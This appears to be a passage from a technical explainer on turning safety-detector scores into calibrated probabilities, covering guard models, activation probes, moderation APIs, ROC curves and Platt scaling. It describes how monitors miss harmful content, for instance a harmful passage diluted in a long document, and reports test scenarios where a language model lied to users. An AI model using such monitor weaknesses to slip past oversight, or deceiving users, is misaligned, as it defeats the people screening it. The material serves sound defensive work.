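# Turning classifier scores into probabilities, and why a 50 percent cutoff may mean little

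## Detectors, scores and the two kinds of error

Companies that run AI chatbots use automatic detectors to screen prompts for dangerous requests and attacks, and to check the chatbots' responses for deception. A detector is a classifier that gives each input a score, and a higher score means the input is more likely to be harmful. Some detectors are guard models, language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. Many detectors convert the raw score to a number between 0 and 1. The detector then flags every input whose score is at or above a threshold, or cutoff.

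Suppose a filter for harmful prompts gives a prompt a score of 0.5, and someone must decide whether to block it. If the score is a probability, the prompt is as likely to be harmful as not. Whether that justifies blocking it depends on how bad it is to turn away an innocent user and how bad it is to let a dangerous request through. But the score may not be an accurate probability. To find out, someone has to check whether about half of the prompts that score 0.5 are harmful.

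Developers who use OpenAI's free moderation service face this decision. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm, plus one overall flag. The document gives no cutoffs that connect the scores to the flags. In a sample output that OpenAI publishes for its guardrails software, a hate score of 0.95 is flagged and a violence score of 0.12 is not, so a reader cannot tell what would happen to scores in between. Developers can also request scores together with generated text. The model then writes its answer as usual, and OpenAI leaves the decision to developers, who should review the scores before showing the answer to anyone.

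### Odds, logits and the sigmoid

Converting a raw score into an apparent probability involves odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p). A prompt with a 25 percent chance of being harmful has odds of 0.25/0.75, or one to three. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, here ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10. Log-odds can be any real number, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Even odds, meaning a probability of 50 percent, correspond to log-odds of zero.

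A logit is a score on this log-odds scale. People who work with neural networks also use the word for the raw output of a network that they read as log-odds, whether or not the output has earned that reading. The function that leads back from log-odds to probability is the sigmoid:

sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

| Logit z | Odds of harmful to benign | Sigmoid of z |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | about 1 to 99 | 0.010 |
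| −2 | about 1 to 7.4 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | about 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| 4.6 | about 99 to 1 | 0.990 |

Adding 2 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 2.6 to 4.6 increases the probability only from 0.93 to 0.99.

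A 50 percent cutoff on the sigmoid is the same as a cutoff of 0 on the logit z. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), is at least 0.5 exactly when exp(−z) is at most 1, which is true exactly when z is at least 0. By the same algebra, any other probability cutoff p corresponds to a logit cutoff of ln(p/(1−p)).

The widely used Python library scikit-learn has both forms built in. Its *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* explains that it assigns the positive class when the probability is greater than 0.5, or when the decision score is greater than 0. Because the comparison is strict, a prompt with a probability of exactly 0.5 would pass, whereas a filter that flags at or above 0.5 would block it. The library's developers call these defaults "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

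A cutoff of 0.5 is the same as a cutoff of zero on the raw score z, because the sigmoid always maps 0 to 0.5, whether or not zero is a good place to divide the inputs. The sigmoid also increases with z, so it never changes the order of two inputs. If an engineer adds 1 to every raw score, the ranking stays the same, but every input that used to score between −1 and 0 moves above the cutoff.

Some designers choose a cutoff other than 50 percent. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast filter for prompts, sets the default cutoff at a harm probability of 0.25 (−1.10 on the logit scale). Its developers chose this value based on performance on validation data. They say that a cutoff of 0.03 blocks more prompts but risks more false alarms, while 0.50 reduces false alarms but may miss harmful prompts.

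### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An invented detector with simple numbers makes the exact definitions of misses and false alarms easier to follow. Its scores for benign inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful inputs follow one with mean +1 and the same standard deviation. The two distributions overlap, so no cutoff separates the classes completely. The following sections use the same detector but vary the share of harmful inputs, the seriousness of each kind of error and the limit on false alarms.

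With the cutoff at a score of 0, the average harmful input sits one standard deviation above the line. A normal distribution has 84.1 percent of its mass above the point one standard deviation below its mean, so the detector flags 84.1 percent of harmful inputs. By symmetry it flags the remaining 15.9 percent of the benign ones. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign inputs, the expected counts are these:

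| | Flagged (score at least 0) | Passed (score below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 841 true positives | 159 false negatives |
| Benign inputs | 159 false positives | 841 true negatives |

The two kinds of error are the false negative, a harmful input that passes, and the false positive, a benign input that triggers the alarm. The table gives four rates.

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags: 841 of 1,000, or 84.1 percent.
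- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags: 159 of 1,000, or 15.9 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful: 841 of the 1,000 alarms, again 84.1 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful, here 50 percent.

Precision equals recall in this example only because the classes are the same size and the two errors are equally frequent. Recall is calculated only from harmful inputs and the false-positive rate only from benign ones, so neither changes with the proportion of harmful inputs. Precision depends on both classes, so it drops as harmful inputs become rarer.

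The 50/50 mix matters when reading benchmark results. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on safety data in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They describe 0.5 as the usual cutoff for such models and argue that it is often a poor one. Two of the models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, reached their best F1 at a cutoff of about 0.1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Changing the cutoff hardly affected a third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, which had no special training as a guard and tended to flag too much.

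This is good evidence that 0.5 has no special standing across detectors, but weaker evidence for 0.1 as a cutoff. F1 depends on precision, which varies with class balance, and two of the benchmark's three subsets have balanced classes, while live traffic may not. F1 also ignores how serious each kind of error is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found that only F1 failed both of their main criteria. The correct probabilities do not always give the best expected F1, and F1 neither measures purely statistical performance nor properly weighs the consequences of errors.

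All of these rates are estimated from labelled examples, and a large test set can hold less information than its size suggests. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent observations if the aim is to predict results for new people. A safety test set with 600 rewordings of 30 attacks would have the same weakness if it were used to predict how well a detector handles attacks that nobody has seen yet.

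### The ROC curve and the area under it

Moving the cutoff trades one error for the other. For the running detector the trade looks like this:

| Cutoff | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of true-positive and false-positive rates that a threshold produces on a given population. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate, or recall, on the vertical axis. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the method during the Second World War to detect enemy objects. A detector that guesses at random gives a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right. A better detector gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner, where recall is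 100 percent and there are no false alarms.

Real guard models show the same trade-off, sometimes a much worse one. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports recall for an existing guard and for fine-tuned versions of it at six false-positive rates. It measures false positives on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and recall on 105 harmful requests that a language model had answered.

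| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, original guard | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Recall, one fine-tuned version | 47% | 81% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

Each row shows one detector at different cutoffs, and the difference between the rows is large. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, fine-tuning raised recall from 24 to 89 percent. No cutoff in this range would have given the original guard that result. The requests are unusually hard to detect, though, because the model had not refused them, so the guard's recall on harmful prompts in general could well be higher.

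Researchers often compare whole ROC curves by the area under them, called the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. For example, suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

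The running detector's AUROC is the chance that a random harmful score exceeds a random benign score. The difference between the two scores is also normal, with mean 1 − (−1) = 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.414. Zero lies 2/1.414 = 1.414 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance that the difference is positive is 0.921.

The AUROC calculation doesn't use a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that, as a result, a change that moves every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC but can still move benign prompts across the threshold. If we add 1 to every score from the detector in our running example and keep the cutoff at 0, recall rises to 97.7 percent and the false-positive rate rises to 50 percent, while AUROC remains 0.921.

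Several researchers have advised against AUROC when one class is rare, because a high value can hide poor precision. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that the measure is misleading. They say it measures how well the scores separate the two classes and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. They are right about the definition, but the critics' warning still applies to anyone who takes a high AUROC to mean that the alarms can be trusted. Van Calster and colleagues themselves say there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful.

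### Three questions about one number

People expect a detector's score to answer three different questions, and a good answer to one does not supply the others.

One way to judge a detector is by how well it ranks inputs, meaning whether harmful ones tend to score above benign ones. AUROC measures this. Medical statisticians call this property discrimination, meaning the ability to tell cases apart.

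A score can also be judged on whether it is a correct probability. Among prompts that receive 0.5, about half should turn out to be harmful. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and it can be poor even when the ranking is excellent. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUROC of 0.91 in their data. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear to need no advanced surgery. Conversely, where 1 percent of prompts are harmful, a filter that returns 0.01 for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but ranks nothing. When the ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong, engineers can often correct them with a calibration map, a function fitted on labelled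 data that turns scores into probabilities.

Even with correct probabilities, a cutoff may not suit its use, because a decision also depends on its consequences. In scikit-learn's weather example, the forecast gives the chance of rain tomorrow, but each person decides whether to take an umbrella, so two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably act differently.

How the prompt that scored 0.5 ranks, how likely it is to be harmful, and what to do about it are separate questions. It may score higher than 99 percent of benign traffic, which makes it suspicious. Perhaps only 3 percent of prompts with that score are harmful, so 0.5 is far too high as a probability. If the detector watches for something grave enough, such as help with a biological weapon, a 3 percent chance may still be reason to stop the request and have a person look at it.

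## What a detector's raw score measures

A score of 0.5 may or may not mean a 50 percent chance of harm, depending on how the detector computed it. Activation probes, guard models and moderation models with several categories all produce logits, but in different ways. A detector's training then determines whether its logits are close to the true log-odds.

### Activation probes: a weighted sum of hidden states

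A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state. An activation probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the products, which gives the token a score. The simplest probes then average the token scores and add a constant. For a text of n tokens with hidden states x₁ to xₙ, weights w and a constant b, the logit is

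z = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b

If three tokens score 4, −1 and 0 and b is −1, then z is 0 and the sigmoid returns 0.5.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes like this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The model computes these states anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The logit measures how far the text's average hidden state lies along the direction that separated harmful from benign examples in training. The constant b, also learned from the training examples, sets where zero falls.

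### Guard models: the difference between two answers

A guard model is a language model that gives its verdict in words. Before it writes each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each one by the sum of all the exponentials. To get a score from a guard model, researchers often apply the softmax to the logits of the two answer tokens alone. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* for models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", "harmful" or "unharmful", or "yes" or "no".

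Let u be the logit of "unsafe" and v the logit of "safe". The softmax over the pair gives

P(unsafe) = exp(u)/(exp(u) + exp(v))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(u) turns this into

P(unsafe) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u − v))) = sigmoid(u − v)

So the guard model's logit is the difference u − v. Token logits of 12 and 10 give a score of 0.88, and so do 2 and 0. If the guard outputs whichever word has the higher logit, it flags the input whenever u − v is above 0, which is a 50 percent cutoff even if nobody chose it.

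Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, compute the score slightly differently. They take the probability of the first token from Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, using the softmax over the whole vocabulary. When that token is "safe", they subtract its probability from 1. Suppose "safe" has a probability of 0.60, "unsafe" has 0.30 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The two-token softmax gives an unsafe score of 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, whereas this method gives 0.40. The two scores are nearly equal when the guard puts almost all its probability on the two labels.

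The difference between two token logits can be far from zero even when there is nothing to judge. Liu and colleagues gave guard models a prompt of a single space. WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5 percent, which is a logit of about −5.3 for "unsafe". Aegis-Guard-Defensive assigned "safe" only 29.4 percent, a logit of about +0.9 for "unsafe", so it would have flagged the blank prompt.

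A score can also measure something other than what its label suggests. In another test, Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge blank responses to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9 percent after the safe prompts and 16.4 percent after the unsafe ones. A blank response is harmless in both cases, so the response score partly measured the prompt.

### Moderation models: one sigmoid per category

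A moderation model often has to recognise several kinds of harm in the same text, so designers of these multi-label models usually give each category its own logit and sigmoid. With logits of 2 for harassment, 1 for hate and −3 for self-harm, the scores are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.05, which add up to 1.66. A softmax over the same logits would return 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Softmax scores must add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one category applies.

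Harm categories usually overlap. In OpenAI's published taxonomy for its moderation model, "hate/threatening" covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm, so anything in that category also belongs under "hate". Perspective API's page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for toxicity, insults, threats and other attributes of online comments, and one comment can easily be toxic, insulting and threatening.

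Separate scores for each category of harm don't determine how likely a text is to be harmful in at least one way. Suppose three categories each have a correct probability of 0.3. The chance that at least one applies is 0.3 if they always occur together and 0.9 if no two ever do. A 50 percent cutoff on each category leaves the text unflagged in both cases.

Even a score of 0 can be misread. When a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI returns 0 for the categories that its model can assess only in text, even though the model has not assessed the image for them.

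### Why cross-entropy training aims at probabilities

Engineers train many detectors, including the Gemini probes, by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. If the sigmoid returns q, the penalty is −ln(q) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − q) for a benign one. For a harmful example, the penalty is 0.11 if q is 0.9 and 2.30 if q is 0.1.

Now take a group of training prompts that the detector cannot tell apart, so that it must give all of them the same q. If a share p of the group is harmful, the average penalty is

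L(q) = −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative is

dL/dq = (q − p)/(q(1 − q))

The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the penalty is lowest when the detector outputs the true frequency, q = p. If 30 of the 100 prompts in a group are harmful, the average penalty is 0.61 for an output of 0.3, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.76 for 0.1.

The derivative with respect to the logit is q − p, so training raises the logit when the output q is below the frequency p and lowers it when q is above p. The same algebra applies to the constant b, which all examples share, so at the minimum the average output over the training set equals the share of harmful examples in it. Guard models usually learn by next-token prediction, which uses the same penalty over the whole vocabulary, so the argument extends to their answer tokens.

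This result depends on several assumptions. The detector has to be flexible enough to give each group its own frequency, and a weighted sum of hidden states can do that only if the log-odds rise linearly with the sum. The training set has to be large enough for its frequencies to match those of the population it came from. Training has to get close to the minimum, the labels have to be right, and the penalty has to count every example equally. If all this holds, the output is a probability for the mix of inputs used in training, which may differ from the mix the detector is later used on.

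The detector in the running example, with benign scores centred on −1 and harmful scores on +1, gives good scores on the wrong scale. Suppose half of all inputs are harmful and one input scores 1. At that score, the harmful curve has a height of 0.399 and the benign curve 0.054, so the true probability of harm is 0.399/(0.399 + 0.054), or 0.88. Putting the raw score through the sigmoid gives 0.73.

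The error follows a simple rule. For a score s, the logarithm of the ratio of the two heights is

((s + 1)² − (s − 1)²)/2 = 2s

At a base rate of 50 percent, the prior odds are even, so the correct logit is 2s, twice the raw score s.

| Raw score s | Sigmoid of s | True probability, sigmoid of 2s |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

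The two columns agree only at 0.50, so a 50 percent cutoff happens to be in the right place, but other cutoffs are not. An operator who trusts the raw sigmoid and wants to flag inputs with at least a 90 percent chance of harm would set the cutoff at a score of 2.20 and catch 12 percent of harmful inputs. The correct cutoff is 1.10, which catches 46 percent. Cross-entropy training with a free weight on the score would have found this missing factor of 2.

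### How training and pooling break the link

Some training methods aren't designed to produce probabilities. Support vector machines, a classic type of classifier, use a margin-based penalty of max(0, 1 − s) for a harmful example with score s and max(0, 1 + s) for a benign one. For a group in which a share p of the examples is harmful, the average penalty between s = −1 and s = 1 is 1 + s(1 − 2p). This is a straight line, so the score with the lowest average penalty is 1 whenever p is above one half and −1 whenever it is below. A group that is 60 percent harmful and a group that is 99 percent harmful both get a score of 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. Real detectors can't set each group's score this freely, and their scores spread out more, but the penalty doesn't make those scores correspond to probabilities.

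Focal loss modifies cross-entropy to concentrate training on difficult examples. It multiplies the penalty for a harmful example by (1 − q) raised to some power, often 2, and the penalty for a benign one by q raised to the same power. Examples that the detector already gets right then add almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to make the detector more certain about them. With a power of 2, the output that minimises the loss is about 0.69 where the true frequency is 0.90, and about 0.85 where it is 0.99. An output of 0.50 is unchanged by symmetry, and other outputs move towards it. This can correct part of the error in a network that would otherwise be overconfident.

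Changing the class mix in training moves the 50 percent point. Harmful examples are rare, so engineers often count each one several times in the loss or train on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. If each harmful example counts k times, the detector learns odds of harm k times as high. Raising the harmful share from 7.2 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by about 13, which adds 2.6 to every logit. A prompt with a 7 percent chance of harm in the original mix then scores 0.5. Engineers who know both shares can correct for this afterwards.

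Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts to make three versions, and tested each on 665 prompts, a fifth of them harmful. The model wrote "safe" or "unsafe", so its cutoff was fixed.

| Training data | Examples | Harmful share | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix meant to resemble real traffic | 16,267 | 7.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% |
| Balanced, including machine-written harmful prompts | 2,336 | 50% | 96.2% | 0.9% |
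| Balanced, without them | 1,078 | 49.6% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Both balanced versions caught more harmful prompts and raised more false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic. The evidence is weak, though, because the three false-positive rates correspond to only about one, five and nine false alarms among 532 benign test prompts. The balanced training sets were also much smaller, which could explain some of the difference.

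Overfitting makes scores too extreme. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can nearly always put every example on the correct side of zero. Once a detector has done this, training can always lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up all the logits. Doubling a logit of 2.2, for example, raises the output from 0.90 to 0.99 and cuts the cross-entropy on a harmful example from 0.11 to 0.01. Training therefore drives the outputs towards 0 and 1, even if the detector still makes many mistakes on new prompts.

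Long training doesn't always cause serious overfitting. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes over the data and saw at most mild overfitting on their validation sets. The guard models that Liu and colleagues tested tended to be overconfident. Overfitting could explain this, but so could other causes.

Some probes are built without fitting probabilities. A mass-mean probe's weights are the average hidden state of the deceptive examples minus the average of the truthful ones. For example, each hidden state might be a single number, normally distributed around 4 for truthful answers and 6 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The weight is then 6 − 4 = 2. An answer at 5, halfway between the averages, scores 2 × 5 = 10, and the sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995. If the classes are equally common, the true probability of deception is 0.5, because the correct logit is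 2 × 5 − 10 = 0. The probe's score omits the −10. If the standard deviation were 2, the weight would also be four times too large.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared a mass-mean probe with a logistic probe, which has a fitted sigmoid, using a default cutoff of 0.5 for both. In one test, a language model was placed in a harmful scenario and given multiple-choice questions, and it sometimes chose answers that contradicted what it believed. At an early layer, the two probes ranked the answers almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.62 for the mass-mean probe and 0.64 for the logistic probe. But the mass-mean probe had a recall of 0 percent, while the logistic probe had a recall of 96 percent. In another test, the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself. The mass-mean probe again had an AUROC of 0.62, but its recall was 97 percent.

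The logistic probe caught 96 percent of the lies in one test set, but it also flagged at least about a third of the truthful answers. This follows from the area under its ROC curve, which was only 0.64 even though the curve can't drop below 0.96 to the right of the probe's operating point. Across the four test sets, the probe's recall at that layer ranged from 1 to 96 percent, so a sigmoid fitted to one kind of lie evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible cutoff for another.

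Averaging token scores can also hide a harmful passage in a long input. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful passage score +5 each and all other tokens score −3. The average is +1 in a 20-token prompt but −2.92 in a 1,000-token document, almost the same as if the passage were absent. Kramár and colleagues designed the MultiMax probe to address this. It keeps the highest token score for each of several sets of weights and adds these maxima. It was more accurate on long prompts than the existing designs they compared it with.

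However, the maximum token score tends to grow with the length of the text, even if the text is harmless. Suppose benign token scores are independent and normal with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. The chance that at least one exceeds 0 is 13 percent for 100 tokens and 74 percent for 1,000. In practice, neighbouring tokens' scores are not independent, so the maximum grows more slowly, but the same maximum is still weaker evidence of harm in a long document than in a short prompt.

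The mismatch is worse when engineers train with one kind of pooling and use another. Kramár and colleagues tested an earlier design that is trained as an ordinary averaging probe but, in use, takes the highest value of a moving average. The moving average begins at 0 and gives each new token half the weight. If every token scores −3 and b is 0, the plain average is −3 and the sigmoid returns 0.05. The moving average is −1.5 after the first token and falls from there, so its maximum is −1.5 and the sigmoid returns 0.18. Cross-entropy training fitted the sigmoid to the plain average and did not use this maximum.

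### What moderation services claim for their scores

OpenAI has changed its position on whether developers may read its moderation scores as probabilities. Its older documentation, as quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that scores now "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. The version for OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, adds that thresholds developers set for one model should work much the same with later ones.

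OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide, where it describes each score as the model's "confidence" and tells developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. It advises them to treat scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

Outsiders can't check the 2024 claim from the figures OpenAI provides. Its information sheet for developers gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like AUROC, this measure depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, and the sheet gives no calibration figures.

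Developers using Google's Perspective API could request a probability score or a raw score. In a 2020 specification, Google defined the "probability" score, which ranged from 0 to 1, as the "level of confidence" in a label such as toxicity. The raw score could take any value and was offered mainly for debugging. The API returned the probability by default where a model had one.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) tested that default in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, using tweets to candidates in the 2017 British election. They sampled 1,000 tweets evenly across the range of scores, and five annotators labelled each one. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that most of the annotators would call the tweet toxic. The scores still ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, had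 calibrated the scores, but Vidgen and colleagues thought its main aim was to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff across model versions.

The annotators also disagreed widely. One found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103. For a label like toxicity, a "true" probability depends on whose judgement counts as the truth.

Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson about the measurement infrastructure that language research relies on.

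Other providers use the same range from 0 to 1 for different quantities. Google Cloud defines the confidence score in its text moderation service as the classifier's certainty that a category applies, and some versions return a separate number for severity. AWS's *Score definitions* for Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building AI applications, describes the score for harmful content and prompt attacks as a severity score, meaning how closely the input matches the definition of the check. This score can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore flags the same inputs as a cutoff of 0.6.

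## Fitting a sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities

Engineers can often correct a detector's scores without retraining it. They run the detector on labelled inputs that it did not train on, then use the scores and labels to fit a calibration map from scores to probabilities. The best-known map is a sigmoid with an adjustable slope and intercept. Platt (1999) proposed it for support vector machines (SVMs), whose raw scores are not probabilities, and engineers now call the method Platt scaling. They can apply it to any detector that returns a number.

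### Platt scaling step by step

Platt scaling replaces a raw score s with

q = sigmoid(a·s + b)

The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and the intercept b shifts them. An engineer finds the two numbers in four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled inputs before training the detector.
2. Run the trained detector on these held-out inputs and record each score with its label.
3. Choose the a and b that minimise the log loss, which is another name for cross-entropy.
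4. Leave the detector unchanged and put every new score through the fitted sigmoid.

Fitting the sigmoid to scores on the training data would give the wrong curve, because a detector usually separates its own training examples better than new ones. Platt adds, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, that SVM training leaves some examples with a score of exactly 1 or −1, which new inputs are unlikely to get. He suggests holding out 30 percent of the data to fit the sigmoid. Alternatively, an engineer can split the data into three parts, train on two, score the third, and repeat until every example has a score from a detector that did not train on it.

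If tᵢ is the target for example i and qᵢ its fitted probability, the loss is

F(a, b) = −Σ [tᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

The obvious targets are 1 for harmful examples and 0 for benign ones. Platt moves them slightly inwards. With N₊ harmful and N₋ benign examples, he uses

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful examples and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2) for benign ones.

Suppose two harmful prompts both score 1 and two benign prompts both score −1. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper slope always reduces the loss, so the fit never converges, and the probabilities approach 0 and 1 even though there are only four prompts. Platt's targets here are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a best fit of a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and b = 0.

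The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, and N₊ cases in a row then turn out to be harmful, the chance that the next one is harmful is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2). With 1,000 harmful examples the target is 0.999, so the smoothing hardly matters. It matters more when harmful examples are scarce. At the minimum of the loss, the average fitted probability equals the average target, which is 0.0025 for 2 harmful and 998 benign prompts. That is a quarter more than the actual harmful share of 0.002.

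The pseudo-code Platt published for the fit contained mistakes. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (2007), found that it computed the loss using one leftover target value for every example instead of each example's own target. Its search procedure was also not guaranteed to reach the minimum, even though the problem is easy. Lin and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, so any minimum a search finds is the best one.

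Rounding caused further trouble. At a logit of 64, a computer working in standard double precision rounds q to exactly 1. It then calculates 1 − q as 0, although the true value is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Platt's code dealt with this by assuming that log(0) returns −200. Lin and colleagues avoid the subtraction by writing the loss for one example in terms of its logit z = a·s + b:

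- if z is above 0, the loss is (1 − t)z + ln(1 + exp(−z));
- otherwise it is −t·z + ln(1 + exp(z)).

The two expressions are algebraically equal, and choosing between them by the sign of z keeps the exponential from overflowing. They minimize the loss with Newton's method, halving any step that does not reduce it enough. They compared their program with Platt's on 110 SVM settings for each of two data sets, after correcting the error with the targets. Both programs reached the same loss on one data set. On the other, Platt's averaged 589 overflow errors and ended at a slightly higher loss, 158.6 against 157.8, while theirs had no overflow errors. LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, has included the corrected method since version 2.6.

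### When the sigmoid has exactly the right shape

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score. This is exactly true if benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Let μ₀ be the mean of the benign scores, μ₁ the mean of the harmful ones, σ the shared standard deviation and π the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at a score s are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two curves' heights:

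odds = π/(1 − π) × exp(−(s − μ₁)²/(2σ²)) / exp(−(s − μ₀)²/(2σ²))

The constants in front of the two exponentials are equal and cancel. After taking logarithms and expanding the squares, the s² terms cancel as well, which leaves a straight line with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²

b = ln(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²)

In the running example, the detector's scores have class means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. At a base rate of 50 percent, a = (1 + 1)/1 = 2 and b = ln 1 − (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the correct map is sigmoid(2s), as found earlier. The intercept b depends on the base rate of the held-out data, so the map is correct only for traffic with the same share of harmful inputs.

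An engineer who doesn't know the distributions has to estimate a and b from a sample. With 200 held-out prompts drawn at random from the even mix, the standard error is about 0.27 for the slope and 0.21 for the intercept. At a raw score of 1, where the true probability is 0.88, the fitted probability would typically fall between 0.84 and 0.91. With 2,000 prompts, both standard errors are less than a third as large.

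If the standard deviations differ, the s² terms don't cancel and no sigmoid fits exactly. Suppose the harmful scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. At a base rate of 50 percent, the chance of harm then reaches its minimum of 20 percent at a score of −1.67 and rises again below that. An input that scores −5 has a 94 percent chance of being harmful, because the wider harmful distribution is much denser at that score. Platt considered this reversal a defect of fitting two separate normal curves, which is one reason he fitted the sigmoid directly.

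His other reason was that the densities of real SVM scores appeared to rise and fall exponentially rather than follow a normal distribution. The ratio of two exponentials is another exponential, whose logarithm is a straight line, so the sigmoid has the right shape in that case too.

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that a sigmoid worked well for SVMs and boosted trees, whose outputs were distorted in an S shape. It helped less with logistic regression, random forests and the neural networks of the time, which were already fairly well calibrated. The finding about neural networks is now mainly of historical interest. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer image classifier from 1998 with a newer 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched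 its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but much too confident.

### Temperature scaling keeps the 50 percent point

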